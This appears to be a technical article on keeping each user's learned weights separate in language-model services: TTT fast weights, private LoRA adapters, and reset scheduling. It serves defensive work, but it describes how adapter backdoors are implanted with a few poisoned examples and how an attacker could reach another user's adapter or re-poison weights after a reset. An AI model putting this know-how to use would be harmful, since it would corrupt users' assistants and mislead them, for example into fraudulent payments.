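When a session closes, the server should first stop accepting its requests, then cancel any updates still in progress, and only then delete the state and reuse the memory. Otherwise, an update that finishes late could write to memory already assigned to another session. The server should also discard a partly filled buffer instead of using it for one last write.

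Keeping writes inside one session doesn't prevent a poisoned document from doing harm before the session closes. It also doesn't cover private adapters that a service deliberately keeps between sessions, which need their own boundary.

### Why sessions are hard to serve together

A GPU has to fetch the model's billions of weights from memory each time it generates a token. Batching saves much of this work because the GPU can fetch each matrix once and use it for every request in the batch.

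If eight sessions have private fast weights, there are eight different versions of some matrices. One session may also need to update its weights while the other seven are still reading theirs. Yang and colleagues note that existing systems solve only part of this problem. S-LoRA and Punica can apply a different adapter to each request in a batch, but those adapters don't change while the model is generating text.

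The simplest safe solution is to serve one session at a time. Another is to run several complete copies of the model, each handling one session. Both keep sessions apart but lose most of the benefit of batching. Yang and colleagues built RW-TTT (RW stands for read-write) to batch sessions without mixing their memories.

### How RW-TTT assigns each write to an owner

RW-TTT enforces its one-owner rule by labeling each changeable state with an owner and a version number. A READ step uses the state and leaves its version unchanged. A WRITE step starts from version v and produces a candidate for version v + 1. Later steps can't use the candidate until the system commits it as the owner's current version.

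The system commits only after every WRITE step in the group succeeds. It saves a checkpoint before speculative updates, which it may have to undo. If an update fails, the system rolls back to the owner's earlier state and version number. It can also fork a state, creating a separate line of versions for a continuation that it may later abandon.

Before each round, a planner looks at the next step of every active request. It describes each step as

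e = (r, τ, σ, ρ, v)

where r is the owner, τ the type of state (such as fast weights or an adapter), σ the shape of the computation, ρ either READ or WRITE, and v the version that the step expects. A batch is legal only if it meets three conditions:

- All its steps have the same τ, σ and ρ.
- Each step expects its owner's current committed version.
- No two steps in the batch commit to the same owner's state.

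The planner also checks that the states are on the same device, since one operation can't process data on different GPUs. The owners' version numbers don't have to match. A table called the owner map records who owns each position in the batch, so that each output and new state goes back to the right owner.

In the paper, an owner is a single request. To get session scope, the builder has to give every request in a conversation the same owner and carry the state from one to the next. The third condition then matters when someone has the same conversation open in two browser tabs. If both tabs trigger an update at once, only one can commit in that batch, and the other has to start again from the new version.

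### Two sessions in one batch

Suppose session A contains a poisoned document and session B is about planning a birthday party. Chunks are 128 tokens long, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A's state is at version 3, B's is at version 7, and the two sessions are at different points in their chunks.

| Round | Session A | Session B | How the steps run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token 127 of its chunk: READ version 3 | Token 41: READ version 7 | Together, as one batch of READs |
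| 2 | Token 128: WRITE from version 3 | Token 42: READ version 7 | In two separate groups |
| 3 | Token 1 of the next chunk: READ version 4 | Token 43: READ version 7 | Together again |

In round 1, the GPU runs both requests through the same shared weights but applies A's fast weights only to A's signals and B's only to B's. In round 2, A has completed a chunk, so its next step is a WRITE, and the planner can't group it with B's READ. The update computes a candidate from A's version 3 and A's buffered text. Once the update succeeds, the system commits the candidate as A's version 4. The poison is now in A's fast weights, while B still reads version 7 of its own fast weights.

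If the update fails, A stays at version 3 and B is unaffected. If a delayed step whose expected version is 3 arrives after the commit, the version check rejects it because A is now at version 4.

The version check alone can't keep the two sessions apart. If A and B were both at version 4 and a bug swapped their matrices, the check would still pass. Isolation depends on the link between each owner and the block of memory that holds its weights, so a builder should test that link directly.

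### Speed, memory and accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested RW-TTT on a 4-billion-parameter In-Place TTT model, using one GPU and eight simultaneous streams. Each stream had a 4,096-token prompt and generated 512 more tokens. Serving the streams one at a time produced 29.51 tokens per second in total. Three separate copies of the model, which used about as much GPU memory as RW-TTT, produced 79.78 tokens per second, while RW-TTT produced 274.61, or about 34 per stream. These figures cover only the time spent generating text, not reading the prompts or loading the model.

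Most of the gain came from grouping compatible steps, which by itself reached 226.24 tokens per second. Adding the rule that each update commits only to its owner left the speed almost unchanged at 226.25, so on this workload a provider can't cite speed as a reason to leave the rule out.

Writes are rare in normal use. The eight streams generated 4,096 tokens with 4,064 READ steps and 32 WRITE steps. When every step was an update, throughput fell to 174.66 tokens per second, still almost six times the serial rate.

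The planner can also delay a step for a few rounds to wait for compatible ones. In a simulation where the streams' updates were poorly synchronized, waiting up to four rounds raised throughput from 272.57 to 276.44 tokens per second, about 1.4%, but raised the 95th-percentile delay before the first token from 50 to 108 milliseconds. Not waiting therefore seems better. Waiting also lets one session's activity affect how quickly another gets its answer, which doesn't change anyone's parameters but could reveal something about what other users are doing.

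Memory is the tighter limit. Eight streams with 4,096-token prompts used 33.53 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than gigabytes). With prompts of about 16,000 tokens, seven streams used 65.58 GiB, and an eighth did not fit on the GPU. Every stream needs its own attention cache and fast weights, so fewer streams fit as conversations get longer. An operator with more open sessions than fit in memory has to add GPUs or move idle sessions' state into storage and back. Adding GPUs worked well, since eight GPUs running eight streams each had 7.36 times the total throughput of one. Moving state into storage creates more saved copies to protect and more chances to restore one to the wrong person.

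The batching hardly changed the model's accuracy on RULER, the long-context benchmark. Over 13 tasks with 100 examples each, the average score at 32,000 tokens was 76.30 with the original one-at-a-time software and 76.41 with RW-TTT. At 64,000 tokens, both scored 67.72.

### What the fault checks cover

A rare mix-up between two users would barely affect an average over 1,300 questions, so good benchmark scores don't prove that sessions are separate. Yang and colleagues therefore checked the system in two more ways. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to 512 tokens in each of nine configurations with those from the serial version, and all nine agreed within the allowed tolerance. They also injected five faults that targeted the ownership and version rules, and RW-TTT handled all five correctly. The paper doesn't describe the faults individually, so a builder can't tell which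 failures remain untested.

A smaller check applied the same rules to four LoRA adapters, and the results matched the reference updates. This suggests that RW-TTT's bookkeeping could also protect adapters that last longer than a session, although the researchers didn't test how well a service built that way would perform.

All of these checks concern accidents. Yang and colleagues built RW-TTT to give correct results at high speed, and they report no test against an attacker. An attacker could send two requests to the same session at the same moment, force updates to fail halfway, or fill the GPU's memory so that the server has to move other users' state. RW-TTT's rules should help against the first two, but nobody has published a measurement of how well they work. RW-TTT also relies on the owner label it receives. If a stolen login or a bug in the web application attaches the wrong label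 to a request, RW-TTT's rules will not stop it from committing the attacker's update to the victim's memory.

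## Giving each user a private adapter over frozen weights

Discarding a session's fast weights also discards what the user wanted the model to remember. A bookkeeper who spends an hour teaching an assistant how a client's accounts work would have to start again the next morning. A private adapter keeps that learning in a separate file, which the service loads whenever the user returns. Both the learning and any poison that came in with it can then last for months without entering the shared weights.

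### What training changes

For a user u, each adapted layer computes

h = (W + BᵤAᵤ)x

where x is the layer's input, h is its output, W is the frozen matrix that everyone shares, and Aᵤ and Bᵤ belong to u alone. Training compares the model's answer with the desired one and works backward to g, the gradient of the error with respect to h. The chain rule then gives a gradient for each matrix:

- for Bᵤ: g(Aᵤx)ᵀ
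- for Aᵤ: Bᵤᵀgxᵀ
- for W: gxᵀ

The software moves Aᵤ and Bᵤ a small step against their gradients. It never applies the gradient for W, because W is frozen. The error signal still has to pass through W to reach earlier layers, but that only requires reading W. As long as W is in fact frozen, nothing user u types can change the matrix that serves other users.

A rank-4 adapter for two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers would have about 2.1 million parameters, or 4.2 megabytes at two bytes each. That is about a fortieth of what Tandon and colleagues' model needs for each open session. Adapters for a million users would take up 4.2 terabytes, an ordinary amount of disk storage.

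In Hugging Face's software for training adapters, a new adapter has no effect by default and changes the model's behavior only as it trains. Deleting it returns the user to the shared model. Deletion also avoids the problem in the earlier two-user example, where subtracting the attacker's write left a wrong answer behind. Other users' updates never depended on BᵤAᵤ, so their weights need no correction after it is removed.

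### From login to deletion

When the bookkeeper, Rosa, logs in, the service has to authenticate her, load her adapter, collect examples from her work, train on them and save the result. It also has to be able to roll back or delete what it saved. Each of these steps can break isolation in a different way.

Authentication doesn't keep adapters separate if the server lets the customer choose the adapter. Serving programs commonly take the adapter's name from the request. If Rosa's browser supplies the name "adapter-1041" and the server trusts it, anyone who types "adapter-1042" gets the next customer's adapter. If the request can also trigger training, that person can poison the other customer's adapter. The server should look up the adapter from the login and ignore any adapter name in the request.

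A failed lookup is dangerous when the server loads an adapter. Add-ons for vLLM, a popular serving program, can fetch adapters from a local disk, cloud storage or a public hub, according to its documentation page *LoRA Resolver Plugins*. If Rosa's file is missing, the server should use the shared model without an adapter. It shouldn't keep the last adapter it loaded or download a stranger's file with the same name.

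vLLM's developers warn against loading adapters at runtime in production, except in an isolated and fully trusted environment. An older page, vLLM's *Using LoRA adapters*, gives the reason, which is that users might take part in managing the adapters. A service with a million private adapters can hardly avoid loading them at runtime, so it has to keep those controls out of customers' reach.

Merging is another hazard. To save computation, a server can add BᵤAᵤ to W, handle Rosa's requests, and then subtract BᵤAᵤ. If the program crashes before the subtraction, the next customer's requests run with Rosa's adapter. Even a successful subtraction may not restore W, because of rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, adding 0.003 to a weight of 1.0 gives 1.0 again, since the format has no closer value. Subtracting 0.003 then gives about 0.996. Rosa's adapter has changed a shared weight, and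 repeated merges can change it further. A server that merges adapters should restore W from a clean copy.

Each training example needs an owner label as soon as the service creates it. If a shared training queue drops the labels, Rosa's adapter could be trained on another customer's conversation. The label should also record where the text came from, because Rosa's session can include text she didn't write, such as a supplier's invoice. If that invoice turns out to be malicious, the operator can find the examples made from it.

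A single setting can let one user's training change shared parameters. Besides the two low-rank matrices, Hugging Face's software can train bias terms (numbers that a layer adds to its output) and whole extra modules. MindNLP's developers, who maintain a similar library, warn that training the biases changes the model's output even with the adapter switched off. If those biases belong to the copy of the model that serves everyone, training on Rosa's examples changes the output for every user. A simple safeguard is to compute a checksum of the shared parameters before and after each training job, and reject the job if the checksum changes.

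Saving an adapter takes little storage because, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, training checkpoints contain only the adapter's weights and configuration, not the base model. Each saved version therefore needs a record of which base model it belongs to. The usual mistake is to overwrite the previous version, which leaves no trusted version to restore if the new one turns out to be poisoned.

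The benefit of rolling back only the weights may not last. If the poisoned examples stay in Rosa's training queue, the next job will train the restored adapter on them. The operator also has to remove or quarantine the examples collected since the trusted version, and replace any newer copy of the adapter that a server has already loaded.

To delete a user's adapter fully, the operator has to delete every copy. For example, NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters* documents that its Dynamo serving software automatically caches the adapters it downloads. If the operator deletes Rosa's adapter from central storage but not from that cache, a server could keep using it. The operator also has to delete backups, training examples and copies in GPU memory.

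### The Separable Expert Architecture

Schneider and colleagues' Separable Expert Architecture is the most complete published design of this kind, although its purpose is privacy. Deleting a user's private package must be enough to remove that user from the system, so that a deletion request can be met without retraining the model.

The design has three layers. The first is a frozen base model that everyone shares. The second is a set of four shared adapters, called experts, which the researchers trained on security, programming, database queries and general instructions. Each has rank 32 and contains no user data. The third is the user's private package, which has three parts:

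- A routing bias holds one number per expert and shifts the mix of experts toward the subjects the user asks about.
- Steering vectors are lists of numbers that the system adds to the model's internal signals at three layers, to make answers more formal or more detailed, for instance.
- A personal rank-4 adapter learns from pairs of better and worse answers while the base and the experts stay frozen.

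When a question arrives, a small classifier estimates how relevant each expert is, and the routing bias adjusts those estimates. The system merges the weighted experts and the personal adapter into one adapter, applies it to the base model, adds the steering vectors and generates the answer.

To apply the bias, the system adds half of the user's score for each expert to that expert's weight, replaces negative results with zero and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the classifier assigns a question 50% to the general expert, 30% to security and 20% to programming. A security score of 0.4 raises the security weight to 0.5, or 42% after rescaling. A score of −0.6 would lower the security weight to zero. If an attacker could push the score that low, the user would get no help from the security expert on that question, even with a clean personal adapter. A rollback therefore has to restore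 all three parts of the package.

Schneider and colleagues tested the design on two models, Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). To check deletion, they generated answers without loading the private package and compared their word frequencies with those of saved answers from the unpersonalized system. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Because answers vary randomly, a comparison passed if the divergence was no more than twice the usual variation between unpersonalized answers. Phi passed 82% of the comparisons and Llama passed 89%.

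The researchers attribute the failures to chance, which is plausible because the system runs the same shared weights in both cases. But the pass rate depends heavily on the limit they chose. When the limit equaled the usual variation, only 24% of Phi's comparisons and 17% of Llama's passed. When it was three times as large, 97% and 99% did. A check this noisy would catch only a large leak. It also runs before the system deletes the files, so it can't find a copy the deletion missed. The researchers base the guarantee on the system's structure and treat the comparison as a sanity check.

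The merged adapter contains the user's personal weights, and the software doesn't clear it immediately, so deletion has to cover it too. The package is also easy to steal, and anyone who copies it could load it onto their own copy of an open model and study what it learned about the user. Schneider and colleagues therefore require encryption and access controls.

The low contamination scores above would be more convincing if the test had included two users with the same specialty but different habits. Nobody planted a behavior in one package and looked for it in another user's answers, or measured how easily a malicious document could change the package of the user who opened it.

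### Serving thousands of adapters at once

Private adapters would be impractical if every user needed a separate copy of the model. S-LoRA and Punica, two systems from 2023, avoid this by never merging the adapter. They compute the layer in two parts:

h = Wx + Bᵤ(Aᵤx)

The first part uses the shared matrix, so the GPU can compute it for the whole batch at once. The second part differs for each user but takes far less computation, because the adapter is much smaller than W. This also helps security, because the server never has to modify W.

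*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) kept all the adapters in the computer's main memory and copied only those needed for the current batch to the GPU. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, it served 8.05 requests per second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Running a separate copy of the model for each adapter, with the adapter merged into its weights, served 2.04 requests per second with five adapters and ran out of memory with 100. Merging was faster only when there was just one adapter.

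In *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023), each request includes an adapter identifier, and the GPU holds one copy of the base model. Loading an adapter from main memory takes about 2 milliseconds, while generating a token takes roughly 30. The system reached 12 times the throughput of existing systems and added 2 milliseconds of latency per token.

Both systems put different users' adapters close together. S-LoRA stores adapters and attention caches in one pool of small memory pages, so a wrong page number could give Rosa part of another user's adapter. Punica sorts the batch by adapter and keeps a list of where each group ends, so if one of those positions is off by one, a request runs on the neighboring group's adapter. These faults are hypothetical, but they show which code a builder should test most carefully.

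Many of the two systems' shortcuts work only because the adapters are read-only during generation, the limit that Yang and colleagues set out to remove. S-LoRA can discard an adapter from the GPU at any time because main memory holds an identical copy. But if the model has just updated the adapter, the GPU may hold the only current version, and discarding it would lose the update. S-LoRA also loads adapters in advance, and a copy loaded before an update would be out of date.

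Moving a request between GPUs could change a user's answers for no visible reason if the adapter changes during the request. When a GPU runs out of memory, Punica cancels a request and restarts it on another GPU, where it rebuilds the attention cache from the prompt and the text generated so far. With a fixed adapter, this gives the same cache, apart from small rounding differences. If the adapter has changed, the second GPU processes the early text with the later weights and gets a different cache.

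One solution is to track an owner and version for every update, as RW-TTT does. A simpler one is to collect examples during the session and train afterwards, so the adapter stays fixed while the model is answering. The next session loads the new version. The user waits longer for the model to learn, but the service can keep using software built for read-only adapters and can inspect the examples before training on them. This seems the better choice for most services.

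### Does a small adapter limit what an attacker can implant?

If the private adapter has only one number for every 512 in the shared matrix, it might be too small to hold a backdoor. Experiments support the weaker claim that a low rank makes some backdoors harder to implant.

The most direct evidence comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Lelle trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recognize malicious prompts, and added 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546. These trained the model to label a malicious prompt as harmless if it began with a reference to a particular technical standard. The backdoor worked 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95% to 96% at all three ranks, so the smaller adapter did about as well on this task.

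That protection is probably easy to overcome, since an attacker might need to supply only a few more poisoned examples. At rank 8, 25 poisoned examples produced the same success rate as about 19 did at rank 16. A larger base model also made the attack easier. With five poisoned examples, the backdoor never worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but worked 58% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter one.

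Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, tested ranks from 4 to 512, mainly on BERT-large, an older model that classifies text. Lower ranks again resisted backdoors better, but they were less robust when the attacker flipped labels at random to make the model less accurate. On one sentiment task, accuracy fell noticeably at ranks below 16. A small private adapter could therefore be harder to backdoor but easier to degrade with randomly wrong labels. Rank may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers trained the low-rank adapters at ten times the learning rate of the high-rank ones.

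*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points the same way, with a stronger backdoor after training all the weights than after training a LoRA adapter.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a single rank-1 adapter for a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. The model then gave harmful answers to some harmless questions from outside the training data. The effect was fragile, depending on details such as the length of the training answers, but the adapter's small size didn't prevent it. They also multiplied the adapter's output by a large scaling factor. Rank limits how many independent directions an adapter can change in each matrix, but not how far it can move along them, so a builder who wants to limit damage should also cap the size of the change.

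In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved a 7.6-billion-parameter model's mathematics by training just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from training the full model. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training on worked examples required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

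The training method probably matters so much because reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, which takes less information than teaching it something new. Hillel and colleagues suggested a similar reason for their success with insecure code. If that is right, a tiny adapter might be unable to store a false bank account number but still able to make a coding assistant careless. A service that trains private adapters on thumbs-up votes should be especially wary of relying on the adapters' small size for protection.

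In all these experiments, the person running the training controlled the whole dataset, which isn't true of an attacker targeting a private adapter. Most security research on adapters concerns files that an attacker trains and publishes for others to download. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats such adapters as a supply-chain risk, and *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) notes that no official body vets them. With a private adapter, the service controls the training and the attacker supplies only some of the text. That should make the attack harder, but a single user produces far less clean data than a public dataset contains, so a few poisoned examples could make up a large share of the training data.

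No published study appears to have poisoned a user's adapter through ordinary conversations or documents and varied the rank, so it is unknown whether a low rank protects private adapters. Schneider and colleagues chose rank 4 to keep the package small and easy to separate, and never attacked it. Using the lowest rank that works well enough is sensible, since it has little downside and may help, but the rest of the design shouldn't depend on it.

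A backdoor in an adapter can be hard to train out. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put five kinds of backdoor into rank-32 adapters for three models with frozen base weights. The backdoors worked 74% to 78% of the time on average, and still worked 73% to 79% of the time after further training on a small amount of clean data. Their own defense, which steers the model's internal signals back toward those of the base model, cut the averages to between 39% and 50%. An operator who suspects a private adapter should therefore go back to a trusted version instead of trying to repair it.

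## Scheduling resets

Going back to a trusted version works only if somebody notices the poison and a clean version still exists. There is often no sign that weights have been poisoned, so a service can also reset private weights on a schedule, but every reset erases useful learning along with any poison.

### Full reset and rollback

A full reset returns a user's weights to the state they had before the user typed anything. For fast weights that state is W₀, and for a LoRA adapter it is a fresh adapter that has no effect. A rollback returns the weights to an earlier saved version, such as last Sunday's.

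A reset has to cover everything that carries a write, including momentum, buffers and caches. In the experiments of *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), each copy of the model began the final test with an empty prompt and a fresh optimizer, because either could have carried earlier experience into the test. The experimenters also standardized the scale of some weights, since certain changes of scale alter how fast a network learns without changing its answers. Comparing answers before and after a reset could therefore miss a difference, so it is safer to compare the stored numbers. Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) did this for a model with fast weights in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, and found that after they restored a saved state, all 39 blocks of numbers that the model carries forward matched the originals bit for bit.

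The saved version used for a rollback may also already contain the poison. Suppose the service saves Rosa's adapter every Sunday and keeps the last four versions. A malicious invoice poisons the adapter in March, and nobody notices until May. By then all four versions contain the poison, so restoring any of them would not remove it. A rollback works only if the operator can date the first poisoned write and still has a version from before it.

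A version saved longer after a full reset is also more likely to contain poison. If poison gets in about once every 100 days, a version saved 30 days after a full reset has a 26% chance of containing some, and one saved after 90 days has a 59% chance. A lack of complaints is only weak evidence that a version is clean. A full reset avoids this problem as long as the provider has kept users' text out of the shared weights. It seems best to make scheduled resets full and to use rollback only for incidents that the operator can date.

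### Four ways to time a reset

| When the reset happens | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of a session | A rule for when sessions end | A session that stays open never resets |
| At fixed intervals | A clock | Poison can last for a whole interval |
| On an alarm | A measurable sign of damage | Damage that looks normal goes unnoticed |
| A small random part at every step | Nothing | New writes continue while old ones fade |

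The random method comes from CoTTA, one of the more careful image-classification methods mentioned earlier. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, gave every weight a small chance p of returning to its original value after each update:

W becomes M ⊙ W₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ W

M is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as W. Each entry is 1 with probability p, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With p = 0.01, a weight has a 37% chance of going 100 steps without being restored and less than a 1% chance of going 500. On CIFAR-10-C, adding random restoration cut the average error from 17.4% to 16.2%.

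A poisoned change would presumably fade in the same way, unless the attacker kept renewing it. It would fade more slowly in CoTTA, because CoTTA restores one copy of the network but makes its predictions with another, which is a running average of the first. Random restoration has weak support as a defense against poisoning, since it added nothing in Su and colleagues' tests once three other protections were in place.

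Wang and colleagues also tested something similar to resetting at the end of a session. The simpler TENT method had an error rate of 20.7% when it adapted continuously to 15 kinds of image damage. Restoring the original weights at the start of each new kind reduced the error rate to 18.6%. They point out that a real system usually can't tell where one kind of input ends and the next begins. A chat service can time resets more easily because it controls when a session ends.

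### What resets did for image classifiers

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested resetting at fixed intervals on much longer streams than earlier studies had used. Each stream in its new benchmark, CCC, contained 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage gradually changed into another. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a model that never adapted.

Their own method, RDumb, uses an existing learning rule and resets the weights to their original values every 1,000 steps. Across five tests it averaged 37.9% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for the unadapted model and 35.5% for EATA, the best competing method. EATA never resets, but it penalizes the model for moving away from its original weights. CoTTA averaged 19.1%, so even with random restoration it did worse than the unadapted model on streams this long.

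On the medium-difficulty CCC streams, RDumb reached an average accuracy of 38.9%, while the same learning rule without resets reached 1.1%.

The exact reset interval had little effect on accuracy. On the images Press and colleagues used for tuning, accuracy was between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval from 500 to 2,000 steps, and resetting every 125 steps still gave 42.1%. Frequent resets lowered accuracy so little because the learning rule reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps. A personal assistant would probably lose more accuracy, since one user might take weeks to supply as many useful examples.

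Resets on a fixed schedule can also be badly timed. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) found that on the hardest streams, about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy. After these resets, accuracy over the next ten batches was on average 11.55 percentage points lower than over the previous ten, and the model took an average of 214 batches to recover.

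Their alternative, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), waits for a sign of trouble. A collapsing classifier gives nearly every image one of the same few labels, so ASR measures how concentrated the predictions are. It averages the model's raw scores over a batch, converts them into a probability p for each label, and computes

C = Σ p log p

C is 0 when all the probability is on one label and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. ASR resets when C rises above its own running average, C̄. The share of layers it resets is

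r = r₀ + k(C − C̄)

where r₀ is a minimum share and k sets how strongly the share grows with the size of the jump. ASR starts with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. With r = 0.5 in a network of 15 layers, it would reset the last eight.

Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to ROID, the other careful method that resisted poisoning in the earlier tests. The figures are accuracy on CCC with a ResNet-50.

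| Method | Hardest streams | Average of three difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| ROID without resets | 12.48% | 34.28% |
| ROID with a reset every 1,000 steps | 15.41% | 35.05% |
| ROID with ASR | 22.21% | 38.81% |

About 38% of ASR's resets still did harm, but those cost only 2.50 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches.

ASR would need changes before it could serve as a defense against poisoning. It often does not reset the layers near the input, so an implanted behavior stored there could survive. It also pulls important weights toward a saved average of their values before earlier resets, which is meant to recover useful knowledge. After each reset, the latest interval makes up 10% of that average, so a poisoned interval would still make up about 5% of it seven resets later. An attacker might also use lopsided inputs to trigger a reset and make the model forget what it had learned.

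### A test where resets lost

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a case in which resets did not help. Many adaptation methods anchor the model by constantly pulling its weights toward those of the original, or source, model. The paper proposes weakening that pull when the source model's predictions are uncertain, and compares this method with several others, with and without resets.

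On the hardest CCC streams with ViT-B/16, a different kind of image network, plain ROID reached 24.02% accuracy. It reached 23.50% with a reset every 1,000 steps and only 15.96% with ASR. The study's own method, which also uses ASR, reached 16.82%.

One possible explanation is that resets do harm when the original model is bad at the task. The original ViT model got only 13.42% of these images right. But the original ResNet-50 model got just 1.33% right, and ASR still improved on plain ROID by 1.51 points there. The researchers leave the cause open, but they found that blocking resets whenever the original model seemed too unsure brought their method to 23.58%, almost level with plain ROID.

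This result deserves less weight than its size suggests. Accuracy varied widely across the nine streams, and the gap between plain ROID and the study's own method narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The streams were also only 50,000 images long, which may be too short for slow collapse to appear. Lim and colleagues found the opposite on the full-length streams with the same type of network, where plain ROID reached 14.30% accuracy, against 25.72% with fixed resets and 28.09% with ASR. Stream length could explain plain ROID's much higher accuracy in the newer study, but it doesn't explain why ASR did so much worse.

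In an isolated system, a clean starting state can still be a poor one. If the shared model is weak at what the user needs, every reset will reduce performance until the private weights relearn it.

### Resets in a language model

Luo and colleagues provide the closest evidence on fast weights in language models. They studied TTT-E2E models that keep learning from their own output. Each stream began with about 8,000 tokens from a book. The model then generated 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens, updating its weights after each chunk. The researchers periodically measured how well the model predicted passages written by people.

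In the smallest model, learning from its own text raised the prediction error by 3.01 nats compared with reading the same kind of text without learning from it. On average, the model gave the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability it would have given without learning. Resetting the fast weights every eight chunks left 5.8% of the increase in error, while resetting every 32 chunks left 63.9%, about 11 times as much.

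Frequent resets also removed much of the benefit of learning. On streams of real text, resetting every eight chunks preserved 44.1% of the improvement from uninterrupted learning. The resets cleared the fast weights but not the attention cache, so the model could still attend to some of its earlier bad text.

### Poison that sets off no alarm

All of these studies measure accidental damage. When a model drifts by accident, it gets worse at almost everything, so the problem is visible. A backdoor is harder to notice because it leaves most behavior normal.

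Souly and colleagues tested their models separately with and without the trigger. ASR's alarm would probably miss a backdoor in a classifier, because a few wrong labels on images containing a trigger would hardly change how concentrated the predictions are.

Other warning signs can come too late. Press and colleagues found that a model's weights grew noticeably only after its accuracy had collapsed. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), language models trained on text containing false facts first defended the falsehoods in fluent, plausible prose. They became repetitive and less coherent only with further training, and even then they kept asserting the false facts. A monitor that checked only for incoherent output would have missed the earlier, more dangerous stage.

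A stricter approach is to check every update before keeping it. Settlement, a method from Luo and colleagues, keeps an update only if it doesn't make the model worse at predicting a separate passage of real text. In the smallest model, it accepted 22 of 936 updates on streams of generated text and removed nearly all the damage. On real text, it accepted 89 of 113. But a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase would probably pass the check, since the test passage is unlikely to contain it.

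Resetting fast weights on a fixed schedule doesn't require recognizing the attack, so it removes subtle backdoors as reliably as obvious ones. Alarms are still useful for triggering early resets, so a sensible design sets a maximum interval between resets that alarms can only shorten and no user's activity can extend.

### How long to wait between resets

Suppose poison enters a user's weights at random, at an average rate of λ per day, and stays until the next reset. The chance that the weights are poisoned s days after a reset is 1 − e^(−λs). Averaging this over an interval of T days gives

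poisoned share of time = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, this is roughly λT/2, because poison that arrives at a random moment arrives halfway through the interval on average.

Learning can be treated the same way. Suppose its value approaches a maximum with time constant τ, so that the model has 63% of the full value after τ days. The average over the interval is

share of value obtained = 1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ))

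The table uses λ = 0.01 per day, or one successful poisoning every 100 days, and τ = 7 days. Both inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a real service.

| Reset every | Time spent poisoned | Share of learning's value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 7% |
| 7 days | 3.4% | 37% |
| 30 days | 13.6% | 77% |

Moving from weekly to monthly resets doubles the value obtained but quadruples the time spent poisoned. The best interval depends on how much harm the poison does. If a poisoned day does as much harm as a day with a fully trained assistant does good, the best interval is about six weeks. If it does ten times as much harm, the best interval is about four days, and the net benefit is only about 4% of what full learning would be worth. If it does more than 1/(λτ) times as much harm, or about 14 times, no interval gives a net benefit and the service shouldn't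 keep learned weights at all. An assistant that helps with birthday speeches is probably at the low end of this range, while one that pays invoices could easily be above it.

The model may overestimate how long poison lasts in fast weights. Zhao and Jones let their fast-weight memory adapt to six subject areas in turn, including mathematics, law and patents. The memory improved quickly on each new subject but often lost those gains once it moved on to others. Later updates might overwrite a planted association in the same way. Poison seems to last longer in adapters, where backdoors survived further training on clean data.

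The model is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes attacks are random, but an attacker who can write at will could poison the weights again right after each reset and keep them poisoned almost all the time. It also measures how long the weights are poisoned rather than how much harm results, and resetting them doesn't recover the money lost to even one fraudulent payment.

### Why poison can return after a reset

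A reset clears the weights, but the text that poisoned them may still be in the user's files. Suppose Rosa's service resets her adapter on Sunday night. On Monday morning the assistant opens her invoice folder, reads the same malicious invoice, and relearns the false account number.

If the assistant reads the invoice about once a day and learns from it each time, λ rises from 0.01 to 1. Weekly resets then leave the adapter poisoned 86% of the time instead of 3.4%, and even daily resets leave it poisoned 37% of the time.

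Saved notes are harder to deal with because the model may have written them while it was poisoned. For example, the assistant might have recorded in its memory that "the supplier changed banks in March". Deleting the invoice leaves that note in place, and the note now looks like the assistant's own conclusion.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model edits its own weights over a long session. When the session's history exceeds 90,000 tokens, the software replaces it with the task description, the model's notes and a log of its work. This reset clears the context but not the weights, and a false statement in the notes would remain.

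Nobody seems to have measured how often a poisoned note brings back an implanted behavior after a reset. The nearest evidence is another experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which degraded text saved from one stream damaged a model that had adapted to different books. The model's prediction error rose by 1.606 nats when it read the text without learning from it, and by 3.874 nats when it also learned from it.

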